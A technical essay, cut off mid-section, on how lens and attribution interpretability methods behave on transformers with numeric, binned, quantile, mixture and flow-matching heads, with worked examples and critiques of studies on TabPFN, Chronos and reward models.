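The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the coordinates the head expects, but training doesn't enforce this. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the residual stream has no built-in basis, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues measured one consequence in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the lens's average distribution differed from the model's average output distribution by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a very large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

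Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a translator for each layer, a matrix A_ℓ and an offset c_ℓ that convert the layer's state into the final layer's coordinates:

tuned lens = W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ)

Training minimises the KL divergence between this distribution and the model's own final distribution, with the rest of the model frozen. The target is the model's output, not the correct next word, so training does not reward the translator for learning facts the model never learned. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth.

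With a scalar head, leaving normalisation aside, the algebra collapses:

w·(A h + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b) = v·h + k

Some translator can produce whatever vector v and constant k fit best, and the matrix A = w vᵀ / (w·w) gives v exactly. With squared error in place of the KL divergence, the tuned lens is therefore an ordinary linear regression of the model's output on the state at layer ℓ, which interpretability researchers call a linear probe. The head's own direction w no longer affects the result, so training the lens fully with a random vector in place of w would give the same readings.

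So the numeric version no longer tests whether an intermediate layer shares the model's output space. If an early layer of the temperature forecaster stored the answer along (1, 2), the tuned lens would recover it perfectly even though the plain lens would detect none of it.

In a language model, the translator is more constrained than a freely trained readout because one matrix has to serve the whole vocabulary. For the largest GPT-2, a free readout would have about 80 million weights and a translator matrix has about 2.6 million, so the directions for "Paris" and "Rome" both have to come from their own unembedding rows through the same matrix. Belrose and colleagues give this saving in size as a reason to keep the unembedding. For a scalar head on a stream 4,096 wide, the translator has 16.8 million parameters, while the equivalent regression has only 4,097. The equivalence also holds for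 heads with several outputs, as long as they have no more outputs than the stream has dimensions and their readout directions are independent. Under those conditions, a tuned lens on a 64-hour forecast is equivalent to 64 regressions, one for each hour.

A lens that stops training early would still keep some trace of w, because Belrose and colleagues start each translator as the identity matrix and train for only 250 steps. A better compromise for numeric heads is to fit two numbers per layer, a scale and a shift, and read α(w·h) + β. This corrects for the changing size of the residual stream but keeps the direction fixed. The gap between its accuracy and that of a regression that can choose any direction then shows how much of the answer lies outside the direction the head uses.

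### What Anthropic's J-lens would compute

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct the coordinates without fitting anything to the output. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the derivative of the final state with respect to an earlier one. This derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian, and it gives the change in the final state that follows from any small change at layer ℓ. The lens averages it over 1,000 prompts, over the position t where the change occurs, and over every position t′ from there to the end of the text:

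J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the logit lens. The averaging is meant to separate what a state generally makes the model likely to say from how the state is used in one particular context. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. The J-lens readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven". The tuned lens tends to skip such steps and show the output, because it was trained to predict the output. According to Barez and colleagues, J-lens readings in Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

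The formula carries over to a scalar head. Ignoring normalisation, w·(J_ℓ h) + b equals g_ℓ·h + b, where g_ℓ = J_ℓᵀw is the average gradient of the output with respect to the layer's state. Computing g_ℓ takes one backward pass per input. In a reward model the head uses only the last position, so there is no average over t′.

The J-lens is interesting on language models because it can show intermediate words, such as "nine" on the way to "seven". This works because the vocabulary supplies a separate direction for each word, and it does not carry over to a scalar head, which supplies only one direction per layer. With a scalar head, the lens can show only how far the current state would push the final answer up or down.

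The missing intercept also starts to matter. A gradient describes changes from some starting point, so g·h + b can put the whole forecast at the wrong level. Using ȳ + g·(h − h̄) fixes this, where ȳ is the average output and h̄ is the average state at that layer.

With that intercept, the J-lens may turn out to be the regression probe again. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a result known as Stein's lemma to show that if the states at a layer follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope:

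average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f is the rest of the network. For a scalar output, the right-hand side is exactly what linear regression computes.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that transformer states are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the state is h and the output is h³. If h is a standard normal variable, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If h is always either +1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 1. The slope describes how outputs vary across the states that occur, while the derivative describes how the output would respond to a small change in the state. Yan and colleagues accept that there is a gap between the two, and in the language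 model Qwen3-8B they found it largest in the early layers.

Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account, in which the average favours directions whose effect is large, steady over later positions and the same in different contexts. The last condition restricts which directions the average picks out in a forecaster. A direction that strengthens whatever trend a series has would raise the forecast for rising series and lower it for falling ones, so its average gradient could be close to zero even though it affects every forecast.

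They also applied the lens to two models that don't process language, a small transformer and an optimal statistical filter, both predicting the next symbol from a hidden Markov process. The lens's results changed with the task as the theory predicted. So the method doesn't depend on language, but both models still output probabilities over a list of symbols. Applying it to a real-valued head is a reasonable proposal, but none of these papers tested it.

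### Layer-by-layer regression

Researchers were reading numbers out of intermediate layers before these debates began. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts that each contained up to 40 examples of a linear rule. Each example was a list of 20 numbers x and an answer y = w*·x, with a new weight vector w* for every prompt. The model had to infer the rule and calculate the answer for a new x.

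The model's head was a scalar readout, u·h + v. Fu and colleagues retrained u and v at each layer, with everything else frozen, to follow the prediction through the network. In the terms used above, they fitted probes. The error fell steadily with depth, at about the rate of Newton's iterative method, which repeatedly improves an estimate of a matrix inverse. Each layer from the 3rd to the 9th advanced the prediction by roughly three iterations. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially many steps to match this.

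Two features of the design make this better evidence than a falling error curve alone. First, the rule changes with every prompt. A fixed linear readout can't multiply w* by x, so it can't compute the answer from the raw inputs, and any improvement has to come from the layers below it. Second, the researchers held the examples fixed, varied the question many times, and fitted a linear function to the predictions, which recovers the 20 weights the model was in effect using. Comparing these weights with those of a known algorithm is a far more demanding test than comparing single predictions. The same method should work for other numeric models whenever the input can be varied freely.

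Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer could run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Three layers prepare the data, and five at the end turn the finished matrix into a prediction. In that construction, the query's state contains no information about the y values until the iterations are over, so a probe on it would find nothing useful before then. The trained model evidently doesn't work this way, since probes on it improve from layer to layer. But the construction shows that a probe may find the answer only in late layers even when earlier layers did the hard part of the computation.

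In a much smaller network, the readings can be worked out exactly. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, builds a two-layer transformer that fits a straight line through its examples and predicts the value at a new point u:

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the examples, C is their covariance and V is the variance of x. Applying the output weights gives 0 before the first layer, ȳ after it, and the full prediction after the second layer, to a close approximation. An input-normalised forecaster also produces this cautious-looking average from an empty state, but in Hagiwara's network the first layer had to compute it. The second layer divides by V in a layer normalisation step, so treating normalisation as only a change of scale would discard part of the calculation. A network of this type trained with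 a penalty on large weights used essentially the same solution.

### TabPFN: layer 5 or layer 8

TabPFN is a transformer for tables. Given rows with known answers and rows without, it predicts the missing answers in one pass, without further training. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFN version 2 synthetic tables built from simple formulas such as z = a·b + c, and looked for z at each layer. A linear probe could read z from the answer position at layer 5. The model's own output head, applied as a logit lens, produced the true answer only around layer 8, and layer 7 seemed important for the change. They take the gap as a sign of "computational inefficiency" on simple tasks, since the model seems to compute the answer early and then keep processing.

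Gupta and colleagues incorrectly say that for regression the model's head maps its last state to a single number. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, documents that the head outputs one logit per bucket of the number line, followed by a softmax, and its guide to the regressor says the point prediction is the mean of that distribution. This documentation describes the current software and might not apply to version 2, but the original paper on version 2, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, shows it predicting the whole light pattern of a double-slit experiment from the positions of 1,000 photons, which a single number per row could not represent.

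The probing results also fit a binned output. Gupta and colleagues report that the probe's accuracy drops at the last layer and call the drop expected. It would be very surprising with a linear scalar head, because the probe could copy the head's w and b and do as well as the model. A drop makes sense if the final state encodes scores for buckets, whose mean is not a linear function of the state. So the study compares a probe for one number with a lens on a binned output, which follows different rules from a lens on a scalar output.

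A more basic problem with the inference about inefficiency is that the probe may compute part of the answer itself. In the same study, a, b, c and the product a·b were all readable from the answer position at about layer 5. A linear probe that can read a·b and c can add them, whether or not the model has done so. If a table follows z = αx + βy with fixed α and β, the probe needs only x and y to produce z. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the rule with every prompt.

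The study did find real computation by layer 5, because a linear probe can't easily multiply a by b on its own, but it doesn't establish that the model has finished by then. The remaining layers may add the parts together, or work out how wide the predicted distribution should be, which a probe for z wouldn't detect. They also have to put the result into a form that one fixed head can use for every table. Probes for α and β worked within a single combined table but failed when Gupta and colleagues pooled activations from many separate tables, so the internal encoding seems to vary from table to table. Converting these encodings into a common one takes computation, but doesn't improve the accuracy of a probe trained on a single table.

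A fixed-depth network also uses the same number of layers on easy and hard problems, so it will inevitably have more than it needs for the easy ones. Removing layers 6 to 8 and retraining only the head would directly test whether those layers are needed, provided the test tables included difficult ones. The lens would be easier to interpret on a model with a scalar head. AutoGluon's Mitra-v1, another transformer for tables, had a scalar head trained on squared error, but version 2 replaced it with 1,000 bins.

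### When a reward model's preference appears

Nadaf applied the lens to two reward models with 32 layers each. Skywork has the plain scalar head. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. For each pair of answers, Nadaf subtracted the lens reading for the other answer from the reading for the preferred one, which cancels the constant b and anything else the two readings share. The "crystallisation depth" is the first layer, expressed as a fraction of the model's depth, at which this difference has its final sign and at least half its final size.

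| Type of pair | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final difference | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

Each row averages 200 pairs, except verbosity, which averages 95. The ± figures are standard deviations across pairs. Nadaf concludes that Skywork assembles a single preference near the output, at about layer 29, and that ArmoRM's earlier and more scattered depths reflect its many objectives.

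The threshold could produce part of this contrast, because only the first crossing counts. If the difference between two answers ran 0, 6, 1, 2, 10 over five layers, the preference would count as formed at the second layer, although it almost vanished at the third. Early fluctuations are more likely to cross the threshold when the final difference is small, because the threshold is half that difference. ArmoRM's results fit this pattern, with smaller final differences matched by earlier depths in all four rows. Four rows are not many, and Skywork shows no such order, but its final differences are also more alike in relative terms. Requiring the difference to stay above 50% of its final value from that layer on would remove most of the problem.

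A second weakness of ArmoRM's readings is that they don't equal the model's score, even at the last layer. The lens needs one direction, so Nadaf uses the average of the 19 objective directions, but the model weights the objectives differently for each prompt and then applies a further correction. Skywork's last-layer reading does equal its score once the final normalisation is included. Nadaf reports that including the normalisation at every layer makes no real difference to the depths.

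Nadaf also found that the two models' curves across all layers had correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 on one example pair for each of three types. Any two curves that start near zero and end at their largest value will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

Even for Skywork, a depth of 0.90 is only where the preference lines up with w. The model could have separated good answers from bad ones much earlier, along directions the head ignores. In TabPFN, the probe and the lens gave depths about three layers apart. To check for a similar gap in Skywork, one could fit a regression at each layer that predicts the final score difference from the difference between the two answers' states, then test it on new pairs.

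## Heads that output bins, distributions or denoising steps

Many current forecasters don't end in a single linear readout. *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares nine of them. Three return a single value for each future step, and the rest return quantiles, distributions or, in Sundial's case, samples generated over 50 denoising steps. Unlike the original Chronos, none of the nine predicts bins.

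A researcher can apply a lens to any of these models by passing an earlier layer's state through the whole head, however complicated. The head produces its usual kind of output, but interpreting that output is difficult.

### Bins

Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) wanted to train an ordinary language model on time series with as few changes as possible. In *Chronos*, they divide every value by s, the average absolute value of the observed series, round the result to one of several thousand equally spaced bins between −15 and 15, and use the bin's number as a token. Two of the vocabulary's 4,096 entries mark padding and the end of a sequence.

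*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) gives the bin spacing in real units as 30s/(B − 1), where B is the number of bins. For temperatures that average 15 degrees Celsius, the bins are about 0.11 degrees apart. In kelvin, the same temperatures average 288, so the bins are 2.1 degrees apart and most of the daily detail disappears. Any value beyond 15s in either direction goes into the last bin on that side.

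The logit lens runs on this model unchanged and gives a score for every bin. As in a language model, the possible answers compete, so we can measure the logit difference between "15 degrees" and "20 degrees". The tuned lens is also a real test of shared coordinates again, because each translator matrix has to serve many outputs. In Chronos-T5-Large, the version on which Mishra trained sparse autoencoders, a translator matrix has about a million entries and has to serve all 4,096 outputs.

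A lens is usually read as a list of top tokens, which works badly when the tokens are bins. If the top three are 14.9, 15.0 and 15.1, they amount to one guess. A plot of the probabilities along the number line is more useful. The training loss ignores how close bins are to each other, because it depends only on the probability of the correct bin. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

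Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a language model's prediction is, also does not depend on the distance between bins. If a layer puts half the probability on each of two bins, the entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 0.693 whether the bins are 1 degree or 20 degrees apart. The standard deviation is 0.5 degrees in the first case and 10 degrees in the second.

Entropy also depends on the width of the bins. The same bell-shaped forecast, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, has an entropy of about 4.3 in the Celsius bins and 1.4 in the kelvin bins. Using the standard deviation in degrees or the distance between two quantiles avoids both problems.

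Summarising the distribution with one number can also mislead. If half the probability is near 5 degrees and half near 25, the mean is 15 degrees, a value to which the model gives almost no probability. If the lower peak's share then falls from 51% to 49%, the median jumps from about 5 to about 25 degrees. On a plot by layer, this small shift would look like a large, sudden change in the prediction.

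### What the Chronos logit maps show

Bao and colleagues applied the lens to the 12-layer decoder of Chronos-T5-Base and drew a logit map for each layer, showing the scores of the bins at each future time step. After the first layers, the maps contain several candidate trajectories, some of them infeasible, for instance because they don't connect to the end of the observed series. Later layers remove these infeasible trajectories, which Bao and colleagues call "spurious lines of thought". The middle layers make updates that resemble one another and leave high scores on a wider range of bins, and the last layer selects one trajectory.

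To test this beyond a few examples, they computed the entropy after each layer on 401 forecasting tasks and found that the middle layers raise it. They describe this as added uncertainty. Bin width can't explain the pattern, since each task uses the same bins at every layer. The result shows that the head typically spreads its probability over more bins when applied after a middle layer than after an early one.

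Entropy doesn't show how far apart those bins are. A rise in entropy could mean several distant trajectories or a single slightly blurred one, and only the example maps distinguish the two.

The paper's formula is also ambiguous because it averages the softmax over all time steps. If Bao and colleagues took the entropy of that average, a forecast that changes over time would have high entropy even if the model were certain at every step. For a model that is certain of 24 different temperatures for the next 24 hours, the average of the hourly entropies is zero, but the entropy of the averaged distribution is ln 24, or about 3.2.

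Normalisation could also raise the entropy without changing the preferred answer. A middle layer may add a large vector that barely affects the head's output. If the lens then divides by the state's greater length, every logit shrinks. With two bins at logits 4 and 0, the entropy is 0.09 nats. Halving the logits to 2 and 0 raises it to 0.37, though the same bin still leads.

The middle layers may also use different coordinates from the ones the head was trained on, so repeating the measurement with a tuned lens would be a good check. If the entropy still rose, a coordinate mismatch would be a less likely explanation.

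Entropy can rise while the forecast improves, as when a layer replaces a confident wrong answer with several plausible ones. Bao and colleagues have some evidence that this doesn't happen in the middle layers. They decoded and scored a forecast after each layer on 117 stretches of data from simulated chaotic systems, and the middle layers didn't improve it. This supports their view that the middle layers do little, but the test uses the same lens as the entropy measurement, so both would miss useful computation that isn't yet aligned with the output matrix.

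They also write that the essential structure of the final prediction is present from the first layer onwards. Part of that structure may come from the input. Chronos forecasts one value at a time and uses each forecast value as input for the next. If the maps follow the full model's forecast, then at hour 30 even the first layer has access to the value that all 12 layers produced for hour 29. Its output could follow most of a smooth trajectory just by staying close to the previous value.

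### Numbers written digit by digit

A model can also write a number as a string of digits. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, attached a small transformer to a network's internal features and trained it to write such strings with the usual cross-entropy loss. On tabular data, these heads were competitive with ordinary numeric heads. They also need far fewer output tokens, since ten digit tokens can express 1,000 values in three decoding steps, while a single softmax would need 1,000 bins.

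Each digit narrows the range of possible values. For a number between 0 and 1 written in binary, if the first digit after the point is 0, the number is between 0 and 1/2. If the second digit is 1, the range narrows to between 1/4 and 1/2, and if the third is also 1, to between 3/8 and 1/2.

A lens reads one digit at a time, and the first digit can be misleading. Suppose a temperature forecast is split evenly between 19.9 and 20.1. The first digit is then equally likely to be 1 or 2, just as it would be if the forecast were split between 10 and 29. The later digits would distinguish these two forecasts, but the network computes their logits only after the software has chosen the earlier digits. The probability of a complete number is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it. To get the full distribution of a three-digit number at some layer, a researcher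 would have to read the lens in 111 contexts: one with no digits chosen, ten with one digit and 100 with two.

Song and Bahri's format for numbers of any size starts with the sign and the exponent, so one wrong exponent digit can turn 15 into a billion. They warn that a model can give such outliers a tiny probability, which is enough to distort an average. If a forecast is 15 except for a one-in-a-million chance of a billion, its mean is about 1,015. An ablation that raises the chance to two in a million would add another 1,000 to the mean but leave the median at 15.

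### Quantiles can cross

With a quantile head, a lens can measure spread at every layer, which it can't do with a scalar head. If the head is linear, the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles is also a linear readout, like the difference between the noon and midnight forecasts.

For example, we can add two readout directions to the temperature forecaster, one for the 10th percentile and one for the 90th. For a state (x, y), the median is still 2x − y + 10, the 10th percentile is 2.5x − 2y + 10, and the 90th percentile is 1.5x + 10.

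| After | State | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A | (3, 1) | 15.5 | 15 | 14.5 | −1 |
| B | (4, 5) | 10 | 13 | 16 | 6 |
| C | (4, 3) | 14 | 15 | 16 | 2 |

After component A, the median already equals the final forecast, which is the coincidence that made the scalar lens misleading. This time there is a sign of the problem, because the 10th percentile is above the 90th, which is impossible for any real distribution. Statisticians call this quantile crossing, and *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) notes that it implies negative probability densities.

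Quantile crossing can be rare in final forecasts. *OrderFusion* (2025), which forecasts electricity prices, measured a crossing rate of 1.97% for a standard multi-quantile head. *TabICLv2* (2026), a model for tabular data, also found few crossings in its predictions. But training rewards sensible quantiles only at the last layer, so crossings could be far more common in lens readings. The share of crossed quantiles at each layer is a simple test of whether the readings are meaningful.

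The test works only on the raw output. TabICLv2 sorts its quantiles by default, and sorting would turn the row after A into 14.5, 15 and 15.5, which looks like a confident and correct forecast. *Bayesian Quantile Deep Echo State Networks for Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) notes more generally that a count of zero crossings after such a repair doesn't show how badly the quantiles crossed before it. Some heads prevent crossing altogether. The forecaster in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) predicts an anchor value and a series of increments, and combines them so that its 99 quantiles are always in order. A lens on this head would return ordered quantiles even from a meaningless state.

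Quantile heads aren't always linear, either. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, produce 21 quantiles with a residual block, a small nonlinear network with a shortcut around it. The effect of one component's vector on a quantile then depends on what the other components have added. Chronos-2 also compresses its input with an inverse hyperbolic sine, so its software has to convert each output q back into real units:

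forecast = μ + σ·sinh(q)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the observed series. Raising q from 0 to 1 adds 1.2σ to the forecast, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds 17.3σ.

### Mixtures

With a mixture head, a lens can produce a complete probability distribution at each layer. The distribution is always valid, so a bad reading has no visible sign comparable to crossed quantiles. It is also difficult to divide the distribution's mean among the model's components, because the parameters pass through nonlinear functions.

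A model might output a mixture of two curves centred on 5 and 25 degrees. The weight of the warmer curve is 1/(1 + exp(−a)), where a is a linear readout of the residual stream, so the mean is 5 + 20/(1 + exp(−a)). The mean is 15 degrees when a = 0. From there, a component that adds 2 to a raises the mean by 7.6 degrees. Two such components together raise it by 9.6 degrees, which is less than the 15.2 degrees obtained by adding their separate effects.

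Contributions to a itself still add up, and so do contributions to the centre of each curve if the head computes it linearly. A researcher can therefore trace each parameter separately, before the nonlinear step. Interpreting the results still requires the curves' weights, because moving a curve's centre by 10 degrees changes the mean by only 0.1 degrees if the curve's weight is 0.01.

Random sampling adds noise to any comparison of two runs. Yang and colleagues averaged 64 sampled forecasts from Moirai and from Sundial. If the samples have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, each average has a standard error of 0.25 degrees, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of 0.35 degrees. An intervention that shifts the forecast by 0.2 degrees would then be hard to detect. Yang and colleagues used the same random seed in both runs so that much of the noise cancels.

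### Flow matching

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, study two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, that take camera images and written instructions and generate movements by flow matching. Training starts with a correct action x_1 and a random noise vector x_0, and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

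The network receives the noisy draft x_t, the value of t, and the encoded images and instruction, o. It learns to output the velocity x_1 − x_0, which points from the noise to the action, by minimising

average of ‖v(x_t, t, o) − (x_1 − x_0)‖²

Generation starts from pure noise at t = 0 and proceeds in steps of size Δ:

x_(t+Δ) = x_t + Δ·v(x_t, t, o)

With 50 steps, as in Sundial, Δ is 0.02.

A lens on this network reads a velocity, which is a correction to the current draft, rather than an action. If the correct motor command is 2, the correct velocity is 3 when the noise was −1 and 1 when the noise was 1. The readings differ by a factor of three, although both runs lead to the same command.

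A layer's velocity can be converted into the action it implies, x_t + (1 − t)·v. This makes readings from different noise samples comparable, but late in denoising it makes every layer look more accurate than it is. For example, at t = 0.9, starting from noise of −1, the draft is already 1.7. A layer that contributes nothing has a velocity of zero, so its implied action is also 1.7, which is close to the final action of 2 only because of the earlier steps.

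At early steps, even the final layer can give a misleading answer. Suppose a robot arm can move past a cup on the left, at −1, or on the right, at +1, and both are equally common in training. At t = 0 the draft is pure noise and contains no information about the side. The velocity that minimises squared error therefore points towards the average, 0, which is where the cup is. The same averaging occurs in the two-peaked forecast. The predicted velocity points to one side only as the draft moves towards that side.

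The number of readings also grows quickly. Sundial has 12 layers, so 50 denoising steps give 600 readings for one sample and 38,400 for the 64 samples that Yang and colleagues averaged.

### When outputs return as inputs

An intervention usually stays in place for every run of the network. If each run's output becomes part of the next input, the effects accumulate. Suppose an ablation raises each new temperature forecast by 0.1 degrees, and the model passes on a fraction a of any change in the previous value. After n steps the forecast has shifted by

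0.1 × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1))

The table compares this with an ablation that lasts for only the first step.

| a | Shift at step 64, ablated at first step only | Shift at step 64, ablated at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0001 degrees | 1.0 degrees |
| 1.0 | 0.1 degrees | 6.4 degrees |
| 1.1 | 40.5 degrees | 445 degrees |

The direct effect of the component is 0.1 degrees in every row. The rest depends on how the model responds to its own output.

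Chronos samples a bin at each step and passes its value to the next. A small change in the probabilities often leaves the sampled bin unchanged, so the next step receives the same value. Occasionally the change moves the sample to another peak, which alters the whole trajectory. If an ablation moves 2% of the probability from a peak at 5 degrees to one at 25, about 98 samples in 100 can stay the same while the other two jump by 20 degrees.

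When Bao and colleagues removed a single attention head from Chronos, some forecasts lost their structure entirely. They extended these forecasts to 512 steps, so the model ran 512 times without that head. The plots don't show whether removing the head has a large effect on each run or a small one repeated many times. This also makes models hard to compare, because Chronos-Bolt outputs 64 values per run and needs only eight runs for 512 steps, while Chronos-2 can forecast many steps in a single run.

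A researcher can measure the two effects separately. In one test, they feed the altered model the values from the original forecast, so each step shows only the direct effect. In the other, they feed it its own outputs. A large gap between the results means feedback accounts for much of the damage.

Denoising also feeds outputs back, but it can shrink an error instead of enlarging it. If only one action x_1 is correct, the ideal velocity at the current draft x_t is (x_1 − x_t)/(1 − t), which points from the draft to that action, so later steps correct earlier disturbances. An ablation that adds 1 to the velocity at all 50 steps would shift the final action by only 0.02, the contribution of the last step, whereas without this correction it would shift the action by 1.

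When two different actions are both correct, a tiny disturbance can have a large effect. In the cup example, moving an early draft from −0.05 to 0.05 sends the arm to the other side, and the later steps reinforce the switch. Wulff and Cangelosi score their patching experiments by the error in the velocity. They leave closed-loop tests, in which the robot acts and then sees the result, to future work. A component with a small effect on that score could still determine which way the arm goes.

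## Dividing the output among components

A lens reads the running total after each layer, while direct attribution splits the final total into the amounts that each component added. The final state is the starting state h_0 plus the components' vectors c_1, c_2 and so on, so for a linear head with one output

y = w·h_final + b = b + w·h_0 + w·c_1 + w·c_2 + …

In the temperature forecaster, component A adds (3, 1), so it contributes 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 degrees. B contributes 2×1 − 1×4 = −2 degrees, and C contributes 2 degrees. The starting state is zero, so adding the constant b = 10 gives a total of 10 + 5 − 2 + 2 = 15 degrees. The same multiplication works for any sum of vectors, such as the output of an attention block, which is the sum of its heads' outputs.

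For a reward model with 32 layers, Nadaf's software returns the bias and 65 other numbers, one for each attention block, one for each MLP, and one for the starting state. A language model with the same number of layers and GPT-2's vocabulary would have 65 numbers for each token, or 3.3 million in total, so the researcher would have to choose which tokens to look at.

A model with a vocabulary also requires a choice of baseline. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so they had to subtract an average from each component's contributions. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would also credit components that merely favour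 letters over other words. They subtracted the average over A, B, C and D, which misses those components. A scalar head requires no such subtraction, and the contributions to its output are already in degrees or units of reward.

### The normalisation scale

Direct attribution fixes the divisor in the final normalisation step at its value from the original run. The table shows results for a version of the forecaster with RMSNorm added, comparing this shortcut with a method that subtracts one component's vector from the final state and recomputes the divisor.

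| Component | No normalisation | Divisor frozen | Divisor recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| B | −2 | −0.57 | −1.72 |
| C | 2 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.41 | 0.45 |

The frozen contributions add up to the forecast of 11.41 minus the bias, but the recomputed effects don't. B's effect triples when recomputed because removing B shortens the state, and the smaller divisor enlarges what A and C contribute.

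*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this gap for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. On average, the frozen and recomputed values differed by 49% of the size of the recomputed effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the gap was zero. The two values can also differ in sign. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that, through normalisation alone, zeroing a head in Pythia-160M could raise a logit difference to which the head had contributed positively.

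Whether the 49% is an error depends on the definition of a direct effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define it with the divisor held fixed, so attribution exactly matches the direct effect of zeroing a component. This choice matters more in a forecaster, where a new divisor changes the forecast. In a language model, a new divisor multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so the top token stays the same (ignoring output biases).

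### Compared with what?

"A contributes 5 degrees" means 5 degrees more than if A had added a vector of zeros, which A may never do on a real input. A comparison with A's average output is often more informative. Suppose the forecaster's average forecast is 10 degrees, made up as follows:

| | Today | Average day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | −2 | −6 | +4 |
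| C | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Forecast | 15 | 10 | +5 |

A has the largest contribution of the three components but accounts for none of the 5 degrees by which today is warmer than usual. B has a negative contribution but accounts for 4 of them. Both columns are correct but use different references, so anyone reporting contributions has to state the reference. A scalar head has no second token to use as the reference, so the reference has to be a second input or an average over many inputs.

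The bias b cancels when two inputs are compared, but in a single forecast it is best listed separately. If the model normalises its input, the series' recent average μ also needs to be listed separately. For a town with a recent average of 14 degrees and a forecast of 15, the network accounts for only 1 degree. Unlike b, μ differs between towns, so it doesn't cancel when they are compared.

Frozen divisors don't cancel when comparing two inputs either, because each input has its own. If a component's vector gives w·c = 5 on both inputs and the divisors are 2 and 2.5, its contributions are 2.5 and 2. The component therefore appears to account for a difference of 0.5, although only the divisors differ.

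### Direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect of changing a component as the effect on the output when every other component keeps its original value. A component's contribution measures this direct effect. The total effect also includes the later components' responses to the change.

Suppose B works by cancelling 40% of whatever A contributes, which would explain its −2 degrees. Removing A then also removes B's contribution, and the forecast falls from 15 to 12, so A's total effect is 3 degrees although its direct effect is 5. The list of contributions would be the same if B depended on the season instead of on A. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this kind of cancellation in a four-layer language model and shows that it can make attribution misleading.

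A component's total effect can also be larger than its direct effect. A component that adds (1, 2) has no direct effect, because this vector lies in the head's null space. But if C reads that vector and would otherwise have added nothing, the component has a total effect of 2 degrees. Similarly, when the head reads only the last token, a component acting on an earlier token has no direct effect and can influence the output only through attention.

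*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared attribution with patching restricted to the direct path and found essentially the same results except in magnitude. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied attention heads in language models that continue ordered sequences such as Monday, Tuesday. It attributed 33% of the heads' usefulness to this behaviour when measured by direct effect, and 30% when measured by total effect.

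Lieberum and colleagues found a looser relation between direct and total effects among the 45 Chinchilla components with the highest direct effects. The top two had much smaller total effects, and one attention head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came mostly from supplying information to later heads.

### Attribution in two reward models

Nadaf applied attribution to Skywork and ArmoRM, using the same set of about 695 answer pairs as for the lens. For each pair, Nadaf ranked the components by the absolute size of their contribution and counted how often each reached the top ten.

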